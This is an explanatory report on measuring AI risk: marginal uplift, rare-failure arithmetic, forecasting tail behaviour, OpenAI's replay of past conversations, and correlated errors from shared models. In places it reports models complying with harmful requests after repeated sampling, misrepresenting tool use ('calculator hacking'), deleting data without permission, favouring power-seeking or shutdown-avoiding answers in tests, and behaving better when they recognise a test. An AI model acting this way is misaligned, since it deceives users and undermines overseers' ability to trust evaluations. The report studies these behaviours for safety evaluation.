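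AI can also provide uplift by saving time. Someone who needs three months to assemble a plan may lose interest, run out of money or attract the attention of the police before finishing it. If AI cuts those three months to a day, an attack may happen that otherwise would not have. The time saved matters less for a patient, well-funded group that would have persisted either way, although such a group could use it to make more attempts.

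The conclusion also depends on what the analyst treats as already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a dangerous laboratory procedure using either Beam, which hadn't yet launched, or Kimi K3, an existing model. Beam helped less by the trial's scoring, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial is useful evidence about whether releasing Beam would add risk when people already have Kimi K3. But it can't show how much either model adds to what novices could do with the internet alone, because no group worked without AI.

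If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each increase can look negligible even when the total increase is large. Suppose each release makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. A small trial would almost certainly miss that change, but after ten releases the chance of success would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. Two equally capable models released together pose a similar problem, since each developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other provides.

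A developer can reply that withholding its model protects nobody if people can already download an equally helpful one. That is a good argument in a decision about a single release. Governments and researchers who want to know how the danger is changing also need a fixed comparison, such as people using the internet without AI, and the two 2026 biology studies provide one.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers marginal risk a useful test but finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm may follow, because people can retrain a downloaded model in ways that weaken its protections. It therefore recommends that developers define in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

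## Rare failures and large numbers of uses

The largest of the biology trials had 153 participants, which is enough to show what AI does for a typical user but almost certainly too few to reveal something that a system does once in a million uses. Most other testing before release would miss it too, and a popular system reaches its millionth use quickly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release.

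### The arithmetic of rate and volume

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in a million. If p is this failure rate, each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of going well. The chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Conversations | Average number of dangerous answers | Chance of at least one |
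|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a large test) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in about one in a million conversations, a team that tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Once customers have had ten million conversations with the same chatbot, it is practically certain to have given at least one.

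The average number of failures is n × p, the number of uses times the chance that each one fails. When this average is well below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one failure. As the average rises, it increasingly exceeds that chance, which can't be greater than one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million failure rate, which produces one harmful reply a day on average. About 37% of days would have none, and some would have two or more.

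Independence is a strong assumption, because when many customers ask a question that triggers the same fault, the failures come in clusters. Clustering changes the chance of at least one failure but not the average number of failures. The same multiplication applies to people, so even if only a tiny share of users are in distress, that can still be a large number of people.

These figures count failures, but some failures matter more than others. Ten wrong closing times in ten million conversations hardly matter, but ten dangerous doses could kill someone unless a customer or a pharmacist catches the mistake.

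### What a clean test leaves open

If the team sees no failures in 10,000 test conversations, the true failure rate may still be above zero. To find out how far above, the team can ask which rate would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be near 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 dangerous answers in ten million conversations. The chatbot may be far safer than that, but this test can't show that it is.

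By the same rule, the team would need three million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. For one in ten million, it would need 30 million conversations, which is more than many products will ever handle. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply this reasoning to a sample of 100,000 conversations and calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

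All of this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that somebody would notice a failure. Red-team prompts are usually harder than customers' questions, so a failure rate measured on them is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Failures are also hard to notice. Nobody can read a million conversations, so companies use another AI model as a grader, and the grader can make mistakes. Suppose the chatbot fails twice in 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. The grader would then raise about five false alarms for every real failure.

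### The risk in a single query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a different reply each time. A query that received a safe reply in a test may have had a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful one, or a 1 in a billion chance. A test that records only whether each reply was acceptable can't distinguish these cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures that are unlikely to appear in a small test.

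Angell and colleagues found that one refusal is weak evidence about how a model will respond to the next attempt. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around safeguards. When each model gave only the reply it rated most likely, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These rates may not apply to larger commercial models with several layers of safeguards.

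Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a set of n queries, where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query number i.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries | max pᵢ |
| Behavior frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ | share with pᵢ > τ |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one unwanted reply if people send each query once | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

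Aggregate risk extends the pharmacy's formula to queries with different failure rates. The other two measures show whether the danger is concentrated in a few queries. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one query in a million always fails, or that every query has a slight chance of failing. Customers who each ask one question would face the same risk in both cases. An attacker would much prefer the query that always fails, because he could reuse it and share it. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can also be high when no single query is likely to fail.

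### Extending a line into the tail

The worst query among 100,000 is probably absent from a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad it will be by looking at how quickly risk rises among the worst queries in the test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then take the ten highest scores and relate each one to the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the highest flood in a century, describes the shapes that such extremes tend to take. For one common shape, the Gumbel distribution, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

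log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues choose a and b by ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to points.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they need the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so:

−log n = aQ + b

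Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The final step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through those two points has a slope of about −5.68 and an intercept (b) of about −19.5.

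| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the testers had sent each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 queries will probably fail about once in 60 tries. With the misprinted sign, the forecast failure rate would be over 99%, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula.

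The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst query in the test had a probability of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 160. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test and that a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight.

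### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them.

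For comparison, they made forecasts with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
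| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method also underestimated the worst-query risk less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure developers who should be worried. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate it.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A company could use such forecasts to decide which behavior to investigate first, but releasing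 a model because one forecast fell just below a limit would be rash.

Counting harmful replies would have required enormous numbers of samples, so in most of these tests the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies repeatedly and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The worst-query forecasts were off by about 17 percentage points on average, and they were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

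The researchers also tested behavior that no user wants. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give an AI assistant for sales or medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average forecasting error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are questions for which no instructions in the test had made the model favor the bad answer. The errors on those questions were 0.14 and 0.18.

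### Better measurements of rare replies

Later researchers have found more efficient ways to measure the probabilities that Jones and colleagues approximated. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they make a deliberately less safe version of the model, draw replies from it, and correct for the difference. If the less safe version is 100 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as one hundredth. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. Outside testers often couldn't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

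With this method, they found that harmless rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. A safe result for one wording is therefore poor evidence that other wordings are safe. But by measuring the risk of 30% of 7,725 reworded queries, they could reliably predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This supports forecasting from a sample, provided that the sample includes the variety of wordings people use.

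*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes using more precise estimates of rare events in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to change the system instead of the forecasting method, by training AI agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst results on a larger set.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produced the most extreme replies, and search near those prompts for ones that produce even more extreme replies. If each of four stages keeps the top tenth, replies as extreme as the final ones have a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They applied this method to runaway length and repetition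 in 12 models, and needed as few as 200 replies for an estimate. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have a related weakness because their test queries and later queries came from the same source and differed only in number. Real attackers adjust their attempts after each refusal, and ordinary users find new uses for better models. The models were also from 2024, and the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but they didn't have the resources to test this.

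### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from what people have already typed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
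2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every listed kind, count how often each occurs, and record the rates as predictions.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

In the pharmacy's case, the team would test the new chatbot on last month's customer questions, instead of guessing what customers might ask, and count the dangerous answers before any customer saw one.

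Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and they left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' products. The rates therefore describe only part of what the models do.

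The team studied GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect but made a real forecast for GPT-5.4. It registered its first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. On April 20, after the release, it registered new predictions from an improved simulation. It first looked at the results the next day, so it could not have adjusted the predictions to fit them.

### How the predictions turned out

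A company deciding on a release may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered 13 cases, across three releases, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the older tests did so in seven (54%).

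Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the gap narrows to 20 against 16 across all 27 comparable cases. Three of the older tests' six mistakes concerned extremist content, where they had recorded no failures for either the old model or the new one and so predicted no change. The real rate had changed each time, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies in the first case.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. The first registered hypothesis was that replay would be more accurate than assuming each rate stayed the same as with the previous model. The results didn't support it (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Many rates had hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That is encouraging, but before release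 a company doesn't know which categories will change.

The second hypothesis, that replay would predict rates better than the Challenging Prompts, fared better than the first. Replay was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess.

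To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. The differences showed that most of the largest errors came from running the model in a setting unlike the live product, and that the age of the conversations mattered less. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of this, but a company can't tell in advance which forecasts an imperfect simulation has made inaccurate.

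The search for new kinds of misbehavior had one success, in a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behavior. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003%, above which they expected to detect any new behavior, and found none. By the rule of three, a sample of 700,000 conversations could have supported a threshold nearly seven times lower. They chose the higher one because they assumed the audit would notice a new behavior only after ten examples, and because they allowed for as many as ten new kinds.

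Checking forecasts against real use can also miss errors by the grader. The same grader labels the simulated and real replies, so if it overlooks some form of deception in both, the forecast will look accurate. Some of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

### Replay in later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the model answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations. In the system card for GPT-5.6, its safety report on that model, OpenAI says it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since then. This is a serious gap, because the comparison after release distinguishes a forecast from an ordinary test result. OpenAI says it will prioritize these checks.

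Replay is harder for AI agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do these things on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated work and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had all these aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, the figure was 42%, so the simulation was somewhat easier to spot.

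The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking the user, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model, although the rates remained low. This supports using the method for agents, where there is little other evidence that it works.

In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that a monitor can now infer less about the model's behavior from its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehavior that the monitor missed.

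### Tests that models recognize

A model may behave better when it detects a test, as Apollo Research suspected Gemini 4 Argon did. More testing can't correct for this, because even a million tests that the model recognizes would measure only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work, without telling it where each came from, and judge whether each was a test or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The ordinary tests covered coding, mathematics and misbehavior, and some were private, so familiarity with published tests can't fully explain the result. The format often showed that they were tests, for example when a question looked like part of an exam.

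Even if a model can identify a test when asked, it may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of the tests designed to reveal misbehavior and in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was much closer to the rate in real ones. An AI monitor also rated the statements in the tests as more likely to affect the model's decisions.

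Replay therefore largely avoids a problem that undermines many other tests, though this advantage could shrink if models learn to detect small differences between the simulation and the live product. Replay also does not show how a model would behave in dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create, so testers still have to invent scenarios for those.

### Replay without private data

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' conversations, which limits what outside evaluators can do. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave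 more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is a good result for outsiders, since such old conversations could easily have been useless, but it applies mainly to ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most linked to agents, such as false claims to have finished a task. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An evaluator would need different data to forecast how an agent will behave over hours of work.

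Outsiders also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error on WildChat for those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty lost the most accuracy. Not having the reasoning seems tolerable for many failures visible in the reply, but more serious when grading depends on what the model intended.

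### Common failures and the far tail

Replay and extrapolation suit different failures, because replay counts what happened in a sample and extrapolation estimates what lies beyond it.

| | Replay | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Real users' conversations | Queries chosen to test for one behavior |
| Measurement | How often the new model's replies show each listed behavior | How likely each query is to produce the behavior |
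| Reach | Failures that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages, by OpenAI's estimate | Tested up to about 1,000 times beyond the sample |
| Main assumption | Future conversations will resemble past ones | The highest scores will continue along a straight line |

Suppose a model gives catastrophic advice once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a single case, and auditors may miss a single case. At a billion messages a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times daily. OpenAI therefore describes replay as an addition to red teaming and to targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

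Extrapolation can give warning of a failure before anyone has seen one, but its accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A model might fail on a small group of queries for a reason that doesn't affect the others, such as an error in its training data about one medicine. If the test includes none of those queries, the ten highest scores won't reflect the problem, and extrapolating from them will greatly underestimate the risk. Red-teamers who search for failures directly might find it, but they can't easily estimate how often it will occur. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also uncover failures too rare to matter in practice.

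The methods could be combined. Williams and colleagues suggest that a future version of replay could deliberately oversample conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correct for the bias. Angell and colleagues would like to apply their estimates to realistic, innocent queries instead of a fixed set of harmful ones. Either change would pair real conversations with a way to measure events too rare to count. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, as a running measure of how close a model is to an unwanted behavior. The forecast could then draw on the queries people actually send.

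Past conversations and present queries are still a poor guide to uses that don't exist yet. If the pharmacy gave its chatbot the power to change prescriptions, last year's questions about opening hours and side effects would be little help in predicting how customers might use it or how it might fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods produced failures that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring access for a limited group of staff.

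## Errors shared by everyone who uses the same model

Correlated errors are failures that occur together because the decisions come from the same or similar models. When errors are correlated, a million users amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, and someone who asks elsewhere for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

### Five employers and one model

Suppose that 100,000 good applicants each apply to five employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them.

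| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants with at least one wrong rejection | About 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants whom all five reject | 1 | 10,000 |

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject the same person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a model, the chance is one in ten, because an applicant wrongly rejected by one is rejected by all. Applicants receive an average of half a wrong rejection each in both cases, and each employer's error rate is still 10%, so an auditor who examined only one employer could not tell the two cases apart.

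A standard formula shows how little repetition adds when errors are correlated. If n forecasters are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents running on the same model bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5. The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

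### Measuring who fails everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure one possible result, outcome homogenization, which means that the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with:

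H = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers, so the denominator is the share of people all k would be expected to fail if failures were independent. A value of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would produce. In the five-employer example, H is 1 with independent errors and 0.1/0.00001, or 10,000, with the shared model. The ratio doesn't measure how many people are harmed. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 1% of good applicants, H would rise to 100 million while the number of victims fell by 90%, so a red team needs the numerator as well as the ratio.

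Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether models that share training data or a general-purpose base model also share failures. They trained several simple models on credit and census records, using either the same records or separate samples from the same source. Using the same records generally raised H but hardly changed the models' error rates. Building on a shared general-purpose model gave mixed results. In the image tests, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a common one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Sharing a model is therefore a reason to check for correlated errors, but it does not prove that they exist.

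*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real hiring, using records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm either recommended them or didn't. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, a higher rate than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment in which 83,000 invented applications were sent to 108 large US companies, and found that the rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce. They also ran 939 of the pymetrics applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent,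 ten applications would have been enough.

This is good evidence that outcomes from one vendor are correlated, but weaker evidence of shared *errors*, since nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) has the same limitation. It tested ten language models from ten providers by asking each to choose between two invented candidates, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, raised the excluded share from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise seems to have come from the models getting better at matching qualifications to jobs, which is what an employer wants. But the models also penalized age more, excluding 20.1% of older candidates compared with 14.5% of younger ones. An employer who switched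 providers would probably not have avoided that bias.

### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

It seems obvious that if an algorithm judges applicants more accurately than people do, everyone who adopts it should hire better staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can be false. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the applicants with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a shared algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The argument runs as follows:

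1. Take an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm gains slightly by adopting it when its rival already has. It has to be more accurate than the firm's own evaluator, because the firm gives up a fresh look at the applicants its rival left behind.
2. A firm whose rival hasn't adopted the algorithm gains too, since it gets a more accurate ranking that is still independent. Both firms therefore adopt it, whatever each expects the other to do.
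3. Because the gain in step 1 was slight, each firm now does only about as well as it would have done with its own evaluator against a rival using the algorithm.
4. That is worse than where they started. A rival with a weaker evaluator would have missed the best applicant more often and left that person for the other firm.

Both firms have acted sensibly, yet they hire worse candidates on average than if the algorithm had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The loss can occur even when nothing goes wrong, so it might easily escape notice.

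The loss can also be small. In one example with three applicants, the quality of the people hired fell by about 4%, and in another with three firms it fell from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, the firms gain from sharing it. Under one widely used model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit for the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

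### The case against the worry

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections to monoculture, concerning exclusion, agency and information, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

The exclusion objection is that a person rejected by one employer will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this doesn't account for the number of jobs. In the five-employer example, 99,999 of the good applicants get at least one offer when errors are independent, but only 90,000 do when the employers share a model. The example therefore assumes that more people can find work when errors are independent. If the number of jobs is fixed, an employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next applicant on its list, and the same number of people end up without work either way.

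A shared hiring algorithm could also shut out a whole racial group, as critics fear, but so could independent algorithms, even if none of them ranked the group last. An applicant whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. A shared algorithm also wouldn't necessarily leave the same people jobless year after year, since any decent one would respond to new qualifications and experience. But much of the objection still holds. If every available algorithm had an extreme bias against some group, sharing one would guarantee that some group lost out, while using a mixture might not.

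The answer about jobs also works only where places are limited. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards are different, because every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Much of what people use AI for doesn't involve a fixed number of places. If the chatbots of five pharmacy chains all miss the same dangerous combination of drugs, the harm to one customer doesn't make any other customer safer, and the calculation for the five employers applies in full.

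The agency objection has two opposite versions. One is that monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects, because they can't learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would reward improvement, and that being able to apply repeatedly mostly helps people with time and money. The other version is that monoculture encourages gaming, since everyone can study the same target. They reply that applicants can also game a single firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that a shared algorithm that averaged many different scores would be hard to game. They concede that a simple shared algorithm might be easy to game, which is a more serious problem when criminals are studying it.

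They take the information objection most seriously. It holds that several independent judges collectively know more than one, so a mixture of algorithms should find better candidates than a single algorithm of the same quality. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the mixture did find better candidates, but an ensemble, a shared algorithm that averages all the separate ones, did slightly better still. They also argue that firms will look for their own information whenever doing so is profitable. They admit that the ensemble has a practical weakness, because somebody would have to collect and combine all that separate information, and nobody may have enough incentive to do it.

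A shared algorithm may also stop learning. If a good option does badly in its first few trials, an algorithm that always picks whatever looks best will drop it, and so will everyone who uses the algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single pool of shared experience is more likely than several separate pools to misidentify the better of two options. Real platforms reduce the problem by experimenting on purpose, and users who ignore the recommendations also help. Even so, in Hedden and Raghavan's simulated job market, an ordinary monoculture learned less than a mixture of algorithms.

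The paper is based on theory and simulation, so it can't show how often real monocultures do harm. It is most convincing as evidence against the claim that sharing a model must increase the number of people who lose out. It offers much less reassurance to people who use a shared model for advice.

### What counts as too much agreement

Another criticism concerns the measurements. To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the choice of baseline can decide the result. The usual baseline uses only accuracy. If two models answer correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independence implies that both are right or both wrong this often:

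p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree (both right or both wrong) on 68% of questions. But if both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each is independently right 60% of the time on the hard half, they will agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones. That is 76% overall, and the extra eight points come entirely from differences in how hard the questions are.

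Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for two large collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 models. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When they included only OpenAI's models, any question that all of those models failed looked hard, and the correlation between the models vanished. It returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

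Models may fail together because they share training or because the question is hard. The cause makes no difference to someone harmed by the wrong answer, but it affects the remedy. A second model may catch a mistake that comes from one company's training data, but will help little with a question that every model gets wrong. A red team should therefore report how often all the available systems fail on the same case, which can be measured without a baseline, and treat the explanation as a separate and less certain finding.

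### Code and forecasts

People can edit or ignore a model's answers, so models that give similar answers don't necessarily make their users' work similar. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for signs of such similarity in 61,565 programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs contain a random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce the result. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. About 42% of the programs with a seed used that number when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 91.9% did by May 2026. The share rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.2 a month afterward.

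Burtch then compared whole programs by their literal wording and by what the code was meant to do. The wording became more alike, especially variable names and the routine steps of loading data and drawing charts, but approaches to the problem did not converge significantly. Burtch's explanation is that people converge on the choices they leave to the AI. For example, a contestant might tell the assistant which method to use but not which random seed.

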